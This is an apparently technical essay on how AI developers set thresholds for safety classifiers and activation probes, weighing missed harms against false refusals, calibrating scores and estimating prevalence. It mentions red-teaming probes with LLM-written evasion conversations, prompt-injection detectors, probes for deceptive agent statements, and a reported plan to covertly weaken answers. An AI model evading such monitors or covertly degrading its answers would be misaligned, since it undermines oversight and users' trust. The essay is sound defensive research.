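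If the developer has to settle on one value, it should average R rather than the threshold probabilities, because the expected loss rises in proportion to R. Suppose R is equally likely to be 9, 80 or 720. The average is about 270, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.37%. The thresholds for the three values are 10%, 1.2% and 0.14%, and their average of 3.8% corresponds to an R of only 25. In the invented service with a million requests a day, an R of 25 leads to the setting with an FPR of 0.01%, and an R of 270 leads to the setting with an FPR of 0.1%, which catches 30 more harmful requests a day. When the cost of a false refusal is also uncertain, the developer should average the two costs separately and then divide to get R.

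### Asking people for the ratio

Doctors usually skip this arithmetic and instead say what they would do. In the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, a doctor imagines one patient with a 2% risk of cancer, who clearly needs no biopsy, and another with a 98% risk, who clearly does. The doctor then brings the two risks closer together until unsure whether to do a biopsy. A limit of ten biopsies for each cancer found, like the urologist's in the previous section, means accepting nine unnecessary ones, so R is 9.

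For a safeguard, the interviewer asks how many harmless requests the respondent would refuse to stop one harmful request, and the answer is R. The interviewer can start by asking about one refusal and about a million, then narrow the range from both ends.

*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* uses ratings instead. A physician rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, then how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. R is the first rating divided by the second. The method suits biopsies, where R is often around 10, but it would work badly for severe misuse. Someone who believes R is 1,000 and rates a missed harm at 100 would have to rate a false refusal at 0.1, and most people would probably write 1 or 5.

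The question should name the kind of request and say what happens to a user the safeguard stops. It should also describe the average harmful request, because people asked about "a missed cyberattack" will think of a successful one.

Showing people the consequences of their answer is a useful check. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compared thresholds for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed six more significant cancers. It therefore spared 15 men an unnecessary biopsy, or 2.5 for each cancer missed. A doctor who said that R was 9 but preferred the 30% threshold would need to reconsider. A developer can do the same check with the invented service by asking whether 15 more catches justify 9,000 more false refusals a day.

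### When the answers differ

A developer should put the question to people affected by each kind of error, including some who speak for potential victims. Suppose a security tester who uses the model every day gives an R of 20, the developer's product team gives 100, and the head of IT at a hospital gives 1,000. The table converts each answer to a threshold probability and shows the daily loss from each setting of the invented service, measured in false refusals using that person's ratio.

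| Who answered | R | p_t | Cost at FPR 0.01% | Cost at FPR 0.1% | Cost at FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tester | 20 | 4.8% | 1,100 | 1,400 | 10,100 |
| Product team | 100 | 1.0% | 5,100 | 3,000 | 10,500 |
| Hospital's head of IT | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50,100 | 21,000 | 15,000 |

The tester and the hospital prefer different settings, but the middle one is a reasonable compromise. It raises the tester's cost by 27% and the hospital's by 40%, compared with the setting each prefers. The 0.01% setting would more than triple the hospital's cost, and the 1% setting would multiply the tester's by nine. Comparing each party with its own best result avoids having to decide whose false refusals matter more.

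Before compromising, the developer should find out why the answers differ. The head of IT may think attacks are more likely than the tester does, which is a factual disagreement that better evidence could narrow. Or they may agree on the facts and still disagree about how much it matters when a tester loses an afternoon compared with when a hospital does.

### Catastrophes

The method is least reliable for the worst harms. Suppose a missed biology request has one chance in 100 million of leading to a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost is $100,000, so if each false refusal costs $5, R is 20,000. If the chance is one in a billion, R is 2,000, and if it is one in ten million, R is 200,000. No test could tell these probabilities apart, yet in the invented service an R of 2,000 or 20,000 leads to an FPR of 1%, while an R of 200,000 leads to blocking everything. Averaging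 the three values of R doesn't help much, because the largest makes up 90% of their sum.

The uncertainty is just as large in practice. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons was low, though higher than for any earlier model and "with significant uncertainty".

One response is to stop using R for such harms and set a hard limit instead. A developer might require a safeguard to catch at least 95% of harmful biology requests in testing, or block certain subjects outright, however many false refusals result. Outsiders can check such a limit more easily than a guess about probabilities, and staff under commercial pressure can't relax it by changing the guess. It also seems odd to add up losses when one of them could be irreversible.

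A hard limit still implies a cost ratio. In the invented service, a 95% requirement forces the developer to accept an FPR of 1%, which makes sense only if R is above 600. The requirement also doesn't account for the possibility that withholding help could be catastrophic, for instance by delaying a vaccine in a pandemic. Hard limits seem most defensible for the few harms where R could plausibly be high enough that blocking the whole subject is best. Even then, the developer should work out the implied R so that everyone can see the tradeoff.

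### The response changes the ratio

So far a false refusal has meant a block. Other responses do less damage to a harmless user and may also prevent less harm, so in general

R = (share of the harm prevented × cost of a missed harm) / (cost of the response to a harmless user).

Suppose falling back to a weaker model costs a harmless user $1, compared with $5 for a block. If the weaker model is no use to an attacker, the fallback prevents the full $400 of harm. R then rises from 80 to 400 and the threshold falls from 1.2% to 0.25%, so the safeguard should act on many more requests. If the weaker model gives an attacker half as much help as the stronger one, R is 200 and the threshold is 0.5%. In that case, blocking is better than falling back once the probability of harm passes about 2%, because the extra $200 of prevented harm then justifies the extra $4 cost to harmless users. If the fallback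 prevents less than a fifth of the harm, its threshold should be higher than the one for a block.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the older Opus 4.8 completed 17.6% of those that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. If the two sets of tasks were equally difficult, which they may not be, the fallback lost about a quarter of the successes, while a block would have lost them all. Anthropic also found that with its safeguards on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, so an attacker gains little by choosing the newer model. However, a fallback may not prevent harm that the older model can already enable.

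The same alarm can disrupt users more in one product than in another. Anthropic's apps automatically send flagged Fable 5 requests to an Opus model. The API blocks flagged requests by default, although developers can opt in to the fallback. With a single threshold for both, the safeguard will act too rarely in the apps or too often for API developers.

The cost of a refusal also depends on how the model refuses. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for almost none.

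A hidden response seems to do the least harm, since a user who doesn't notice it can't be annoyed. A trade-off between kinds of error led Anthropic to plan to weaken Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development without telling users. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives.

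The plan risked damaging users' trust despite its low error rate. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called losing access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Once users know that a model may secretly do worse, they have reason to doubt all of its answers, however few requests the change affects. Estimating harm per false refusal misses this effect because it falls on every user. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that developers should take guarantees about how a model runs as seriously as their published descriptions of its intended behavior. When Anthropic dropped the secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives, so it accepted more errors in order to make them visible.

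### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology queries to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, explains that tests had shown Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker abilities "they could not find anywhere else", and that misuse could be catastrophic.

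The cost of a false refusal depends on what the user would otherwise have had. Anthropic did not yet have a precise classifier when it released Fable 5 with a very broad one, and it said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little from the broad classifier, since they could use an Opus model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. The cost of a false refusal grew once Anthropic could build a better classifier.

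Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should catch, with advice from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. On August 7 it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less useful to a malicious user.

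An 85% drop can come from three changes. A developer can raise the existing classifier's threshold, which reduces false refusals but lets more harm through. It can build a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, which can reduce false refusals without extra misses. Or it can redefine what counts as harmful and allow some requests that the safeguard used to block on purpose. Anthropic described new rules, a retrained classifier that makes finer distinctions, and a smaller "safety margin", its term for the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It had deliberately made the corresponding margin for cybersecurity larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

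The difference affects whether the change is an improvement. If a launch classifier stops all of 10,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them harmful, an 85% cut leaves 1,500 stopped. If those include all 20 harmful requests, the new classifier is better at any cost ratio. If they include only 18, it misses two more harms a day but makes about 8,500 fewer false refusals, which is an improvement only if R is below about 4,250. R could easily be higher than that for a catastrophic harm.

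Anthropic did not publish a missed-harm rate for the new classifier. It said the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful applications). It described the classifier only as a smaller AI system and didn't say whether it reads activations. For Opus 5, by contrast, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's activations on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second model. The biology case is therefore evidence about how a developer weighs false refusals against missed harms, but not about how well activation monitors work.

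Anthropic's later descriptions show why it is important to check what a percentage counts. The 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks in August, but in the September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool and attributed part of the drop to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That policy change would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had not improved.

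### Different thresholds for vetted users

Professional biologists and security testers gained little from the August change, because their ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are meant to stop. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can also cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

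The probability that a request is harmful depends partly on who is asking. Suppose a request gets a score that is 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If one in 10,000 requests from the public is harmful, the request has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.25% threshold for falling back to a model that is no use to an attacker. If vetting users reduces the rate to one in a million, the chance is about 0.005%, and the safeguard should let the request through. A false refusal also tends to cost a professional more, which lowers R and raises the threshold further.

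Anthropic applies this idea to cybersecurity through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three levels of access with reduced blocking. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Organizations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later.

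The Life Sciences Verification Program enrolled its first participants in August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Biologists and chemists have to use Opus models for professional research until they get access. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants likewise need a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution.

A missed harm is at least as serious when the user is vetted, and may be more serious, because vetted users get stronger models with fewer restrictions and an attacker who stole an account would get the same access. That is a good reason for Anthropic to require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access by December 15, 2026. The public threshold still applies to anyone who can't get verified, such as an amateur biologist or a researcher in a country the program doesn't yet cover, so the estimate of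 R for the public service should include false refusals of their requests.

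## Turning a probe score into a probability of harm

Blocking a request when its probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + R) requires an estimate of that probability. A probe's score is between 0 and 1, but it usually isn't an accurate probability for real traffic, because developers tend to train probes on data with a much higher proportion of harmful examples, often half. A probe trained on half-harmful data gives scores that are at best accurate when half of all requests are harmful.

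### Correcting for the mix of training examples

Suppose a probe is trained on balanced data and is well calibrated on such data, so 99% of the examples that score 0.99 are harmful. That score is then 99 times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. In the invented service, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. For each harmful request that scores 0.99, about 101 harmless requests get the same score, so a request with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful.

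The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If s is the score and π₀ is the share of harmful examples in the training data, then

odds of harm = s/(1 − s) × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

With balanced training data the last bracket equals 1, and a score of 0.99 gives odds of about 99 × 0.0001, or 0.0099.

Blocking is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed 1/R. Solving for the score gives the cut-off:

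s/(1 − s) = (1 − π)/(π × R) × π₀/(1 − π₀).

With balanced training data, the right-hand side is about 10 for R = 1,000, so the cut-off is 10/11, or 0.91. For R = 100, the cut-off is 0.99. The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at its best operating point, so both calculations give the same decision.

A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, which is right only if R is 9,999. A developer who keeps 0.5 because it looks neutral is treating one missed harm as being as bad as about 10,000 false refusals.

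Balanced training data distort medical predictions in the same way. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Balancing the training data left the AUROC at about 0.8 but made the predicted risks much too high. The average error in log odds was between 1.3 and 1.5, close to the 1.4 that the formula predicts for this change in the class mix. At threshold probabilities of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody. For a balanced probe in the invented service, the corresponding error would be 9.2.

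Probe training data is not always balanced, so the developer has to check π₀, the share of harmful examples in it. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. When they had only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than balancing the two. Giving harmful examples more weight during training also changes the effective π₀.

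### When more than the mix changes

The correction is valid only if harmful requests have the same distribution of scores in deployment as in training, and harmless requests do too. Only the mix of harmful and harmless requests may differ, a change that *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift and that is also known as label shift. In a simulation where this condition held, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that correcting for the new mix restored nearly perfect calibration.

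Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, think the condition holds in many clinical settings, where a patient's symptoms reflect the disease and populations differ in how common the disease is. It is less plausible for chatbots, because harmless requests vary a lot between products. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Those thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS, another such collection. If harmful requests scored the same in both collections and were equally common, the odds that an alarm was genuine would be 2 to 3.6 times lower on LMSYS.

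A developer can measure how harmless requests score using its own traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. It is much harder to check how harmful requests score, because people who write them for a training set may phrase them more openly than someone trying to get past a safeguard.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The correction also requires scores that are calibrated for the training mix, and often they aren't. A probe may overfit its training examples and give scores that are too extreme. Combining token scores can also break calibration, since the maximum of a thousand token probabilities is not the probability that the request is harmful. Two standard methods convert scores into probabilities using labelled examples held out from training.

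Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives it as

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(A × score + B)),

where the labelled examples determine A and B. A common variant uses the log odds of the score instead of the score itself. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the fitted curve for one group of decisions multiplied the log odds by 0.25 and subtracted 0.45. That turns a stated confidence of 0.999 into about 0.78.

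Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the examples by score and, wherever a group has a larger share of harmful cases than the group above it, merges the two and gives both their average share. For example, if 2% of one group is harmful and 1% of an equally large group above it, both get 1.5%. The fitted probability therefore rises in steps rather than along a smooth curve.

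Both methods are unreliable when harmful examples are scarce. Isotonic regression gives a probability of zero to every score below that of the lowest-scoring harmful example, and 100% to the top score if that example is harmful. At R = 1,000, the cut-off depends on the step near 0.1%, where there is about one harmful example per thousand, so a single wrong label can move it a long way. Platt scaling is steadier because it fits only two numbers. But if the true relationship departs from the shape of Platt's curve near the cut-off, the estimates there will be wrong, and a sample with five harmful examples won't reveal the error. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a safety system for AI agents that uses Platt scaling because there were only 60 calibration examples, too few to trust isotonic regression.

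A random sample of 100,000 requests from the hypothetical service would contain only about ten harmful ones, so fitting the curve on a set with many more harmful examples is usually better. The prior-odds correction is then applied with the harmful share of that set as π₀.

### How well calibrated are activation probes?

Few studies have measured how closely a probe's predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of harm, and most of them report the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group cases by predicted probability, find the gap in each group between the average prediction and the actual frequency of harm, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. By convention, an error below 0.05 is considered good.

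The most detailed evidence comes from probes that detect medical errors rather than misuse. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on four open models to detect whether an answer to an exam question was correct. They tested each probe on four writing styles, from textbook prose to casual slang, giving 16 combinations of model and style. The average calibration error was 0.341 for the raw scores, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. Even with Platt scaling, only one combination had an error below 0.05.

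The raw scores were clearly unusable as probabilities, but the error that remained after Platt scaling is harder to interpret because each final test had only about 100 cases, split into ten groups. With so few cases per group, even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an error of roughly 0.1 by chance. The small samples probably also explain why isotonic regression did worse.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their probes, which detect high-stakes conversations. The probes were poorly calibrated on some datasets and generally underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the same probes could still greatly overestimate risk in ordinary traffic if high-stakes conversations are much rarer there.

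Other studies found better calibration. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports reasonably good calibration for more complex safety probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two kinds of linear probe had calibration errors of 0.010 or less on four types of text, but the test was small and the task was different. Greater complexity doesn't seem to improve calibration in general. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per subject to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and logistic regression was better calibrated than small neural networks. None of these studies tested a probe on traffic in which only one case in thousands was harmful.

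A low calibration error would not mean much there anyway. *Knowing the Store* (2026) recalibrated a score for whether an AI agent's stored memory covers a question, which it did for 35 of 588 questions. Platt-style scaling cut the calibration error from 0.174 to 0.003, but giving every question the same 6% probability would have cut it to zero. Likewise, a probe that gives every request in the invented service a 0.01% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but catches no harmful requests. Even a calibration error of 0.01 is ten times the threshold probability at R = 1,000.

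Decisions can be correct even when some of the probabilities are wrong. Flores and colleagues point out that it is enough for every score above the cut-off to have a true probability above p_t and every score below it to have a true probability below p_t. If p_t is 1%, a probe that gives 60% when the true probability is 20% still leads to the correct decision.

In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) assume that some error near the threshold is unavoidable and choose the threshold that minimises the worst loss possible for a given calibration error. For example, if p_t is 5% and a patient's predicted risk is 4%, treating may be the safer choice, because missing a disease is 19 times as bad as treating unnecessarily. This approach works badly for very small thresholds. If p_t is 0.1% and every prediction could be off by one percentage point, even a request with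 a predicted risk of zero might have a 1% chance of being harmful, so the same reasoning would lead to blocking every request.

### Estimating how common harm is

The prior-odds correction needs the prevalence π, which is best estimated from the developer's own traffic. The simplest method is to draw requests at random, including ones that the monitor let through, and have reviewers label them. A sample of 100,000 requests from the invented service would contain about ten harmful ones, though the count could easily be six or fifteen by chance.

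Sampling suspicious requests more often makes better use of reviewers' time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. An item is more likely to enter the daily sample if it has many views or a high risk score, but every item has some chance. The estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be sampled, which cancels the bias from uneven sampling. With the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

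Weighting the sample too heavily toward flagged requests can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a developer uses the invented probe's 1% FPR setting to divide a day's traffic, and reviewers label 5,000 of the roughly 10,000 flagged requests and 5,000 of the 990,000 others. They will find about half of the 95 harmful requests that the probe caught, but usually none of the five it missed. If they do find one, it counts as about 198 requests, and the estimate jumps from about 95 harmful requests a day to nearly 300. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very strong weighting made the uncertainty almost three times as large as moderate weighting did.

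Reviewers also make mistakes, whether they are people or language models. When harm is rare, their false positives do the most damage to the estimate. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would label about 1,090 requests in a million as harmful, when only 100 are. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

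π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

All three quantities on the right describe the reviewer, not the probe. In this example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives the correct prevalence of 0.0001. But the developer has to know the reviewer's FPR almost exactly. If the developer thought it was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would roughly double, and at 0.11% it would be negative.

A medical example has the same weakness. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost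 no infections. Most of the uncertainty came from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates used in the correction from three labels, and three of its four corrected estimates were below zero.

A developer should therefore use most of its validation labels on harmless requests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate and a procedure for dividing human labels between the two classes. The formula multiplies uncertainty about the TPR by the prevalence, so it hardly matters when harm is rare, while uncertainty about the FPR keeps almost its full weight.

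Having people check everything the AI reviewer flags may work even better. A sample of 100,000 requests would need about 109 checks. If the people make no mistakes, only the reviewer's misses remain, and the estimate is 0.00009 instead of 0.0001. That error is too small to affect the choice of cut-off. But if the reviewer misses most harmful requests, checking the ones it flags won't fix the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI judge of customer-service transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. When such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could still be high.

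### The bias from reviewing only alarms

Many developers already have people review the requests a monitor flags, but a prevalence estimate based only on those reviews leaves out the harmful requests the monitor missed. With the invented probe at an FPR of 0.1%, reviewers would find 80 harmful requests a day among about 1,080 alarms. They would estimate the prevalence at 0.00008 and might conclude that the probe catches every harmful request, because nobody reviewed the 20 it missed.

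The bias gets worse as the cut-off rises. At an FPR of 0.01%, the same reviewers would find only 50 harmful requests, even if users sent just as many as before. A developer who concluded that harmful requests had become rarer and raised the cut-off again would find even fewer.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA testing, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some level, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about cancer in the other men. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. The bias makes the TPR look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that it also makes a test look worse at clearing healthy people, since most of the healthy people who get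 checked had false positives.

A correction by Begg and Greenes estimates how many unchecked patients with negative results were ill, using the patients with negative results who were checked. It needs some unflagged cases to have been checked, and as the title of the PSA paper suggests, it is unreliable when there are few false negatives. One or two missed cases then determine the whole estimate, just as one missed request stood for 198 in the audit above. So a developer needs to audit a random sample of unflagged traffic regularly, even if most audits find nothing.

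### If the prevalence is wrong by a factor of ten

Even after an audit, the true value of π may be several times higher or lower than the estimate. The table shows the right cut-off for a calibrated probe trained on balanced data.

| Prevalence | Cut-off at R = 100 | Cut-off at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

When harm is rare, the cut-off depends almost entirely on the prevalence π multiplied by R, so overestimating π tenfold shifts the cut-off about as much as overestimating R tenfold. Prevalence varies between kinds of harm, so a developer should not combine the π for all harmful requests with the R for biological weapons.

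A wrong estimate of π can raise the cost by a moderate or large amount. In the invented service, a developer with R = 100 should choose an FPR of 0.1%, at a daily cost equivalent to 3,000 false refusals. Underestimating π tenfold would lead the developer to choose 0.01%, which costs 5,100, and overestimating it tenfold would lead to 1%, which costs 10,500. With R = 1,000, underestimating π tenfold raises the cost from 15,000 to 21,000, but overestimating it tenfold changes nothing, because 1% remains the best of the three settings.

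When the developer must choose one cut-off for several possible prevalences, they should average the prevalences rather than the cut-offs, for the same reason as with R. If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is 0.00037, which gives a cut-off of 0.73 at R = 1,000. This is lower than the 0.91 for the middle value because misses would do so much harm at the highest prevalence.

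### Choosing a cut-off without probabilities

A developer can avoid calibration by using the search described earlier, which picks the cut-off that does best on held-out data for the chosen R and π. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of their cyber-misuse probes on raw scores, without converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The search works regardless of how many harmful examples the training data contained. It suits a product with one kind of response, a stable mix of users, and enough labelled cases to measure both error rates near the cut-off.

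Without calibration, the developer can use the score only to apply the chosen cut-off. A calibrated score of 0.98 from a balanced probe means that the evidence is about 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The developer can combine that ratio with a lower prevalence for vetted users, a warning about a particular account, or a smaller R for a milder response. A cut-off alone only determines whether to act under the conditions it was chosen for, so the developer must search for a new one for each new combination. Reviewers also can't tell from an uncalibrated score whether an alarm has a 1% or a 50% chance of being genuine.

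The search can also pick a threshold that happens to suit the held-out data. When Gao set thresholds to limit the false-positive rate to 10% on an agent benchmark, two of the monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate for each writing style, and for one of their models it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

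## How developers set thresholds today, and what their choices imply

Few developers publish a cost ratio. Most choose a threshold by some other rule, such as a familiar default, a limit on false positives, or the best score on a test set. Each of these choices still implies a cost ratio, namely the R for which the chosen threshold would be the best one. Solving the earlier condition for the best point on the ROC curve gives

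R = (1 − π) / (π × slope),

where the slope is how fast the TPR rises with the FPR at the chosen threshold. If the developer would reject that R when asked directly, the threshold is probably wrong.

The table gives the implied R for several common rules in the invented service, where one request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Rule | Implied R |
|---|---|
| Act when a calibrated probe trained on balanced data scores above 0.5 | 9,999 |
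| Allow 0.1% false positives | about 85 to 520 for the three probes described below |
| Maximise TPR − FPR (the Youden index) | 9,999 |
| Maximise F1 on a test set that is half harmful | 9,999 or more |
| Maximise F1 on real traffic | 2 to 30 for the invented probe |
| Weight the error rates as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes | about 1,000 |

### A default of 0.5

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had language models write conversations meant to fool a probe for high-stakes interactions. They used a threshold of 0.5 because the scores run from 0 to 1 and the training data were balanced. As the previous section showed, using that threshold in the invented service implies that one missed harm is as bad as about 10,000 false refusals.

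The R implied by the default threshold of 0.5 depends on the training mix. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) used this threshold for a probe that detects harmful behaviour by AI agents, and gave harmful and harmless examples equal total weight in training, so the implied R is again 9,999. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) also used 0.5, for a probe trained on safe instructions and two kinds of jailbreak. If those three groups were equally large, two thirds of the examples would be harmful, and the implied R would be about 20,000.

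Some monitors use a default threshold that isn't a probability. Latent Guard, which Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) re-implemented in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, flags a prompt when its activations are at least as similar to those of the average harmful prompt as to those of the average harmless one. The R implied by this default can only be estimated from the slope of the monitor's ROC curve, not calculated directly from the score.

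A default threshold can produce many false positives when nobody has checked its error rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious instructions hidden in the data an AI agent receives. These detectors read text rather than activations. At a threshold of 0.5, one called ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of attacks but flagged 20% of harmless inputs. With the same error rates in the invented service, it would stop about 200,000 harmless requests a day and catch 59 harmful ones, which is better than having no detector only if R is above about 3,400. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because at an FPR of 1% it caught only 0.5% of attacks.

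The best argument for a threshold of 0.5 is that it needs no tuning, so researchers can't adjust it to make their results look better. Blandfort and Graham were looking for weaknesses in a probe, and almost any fixed threshold will do for that purpose. The implied ratio may be about right for the worst harms, but it would be far too high for most other requests. In the earlier example of a biology request that might lead to a catastrophe, plausible values of R ranged from 2,000 to 200,000.

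Developers can also build 0.5 into a design less obviously. The probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* computes extra terms only while its score stays inside a band centred on 0.5. A developer whose cut-off is 0.91 would get more from that extra computation by centring the band on 0.91.

### A fixed false positive rate

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, sets a limit on refusals instead. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare a probe with separate classifier models, they set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, then measured how many attacks got through.

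This rule doesn't correspond to a single cost ratio. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve for harmless requests and another of the same width for harmful ones, centred some number of standard deviations higher. The table shows three such probes, all with an FPR of 0.1%.

| Distance between the centres | TPR | ROC slope | Implied R if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful | Implied R if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
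|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 46% | 118 | 85 | 850 |
| 4 standard deviations | 82% | 78 | 128 | 1,300 |
| 5 standard deviations | 97% | 19 | 520 | 5,200 |

If a developer replaces the middle probe with the best one and keeps the 0.1% FPR limit, the implied R roughly quadruples, even though the developer's view of the costs hasn't changed. A developer who still believed R was 128 should lower the FPR to about 0.04%. The TPR would then be 95% instead of 97%, and users would get fewer than half as many false refusals. With a fixed FPR, a better probe catches more harm but doesn't reduce false refusals.

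Real probes can be much worse at low FPRs than these bell curves suggest. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, using a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. For several kinds of attack, the detection rate was well below what equal-width bell curves with the same AUROC would give.

The choice between two round numbers for the false positive limit can also greatly change how much a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%, a third as many. It is hard to justify either limit without some view of how bad a missed deception is compared with a false alarm.

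A refusal rate on WildChat also only approximates the refusal rate on the developer's own traffic. Anthropic's previous system and a newer single classifier, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively. The gap between reference data and new data can be much larger. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a probe's threshold for 5% false positives in one domain and applied it in others. The median false positive rate in those domains was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26% to 31%.

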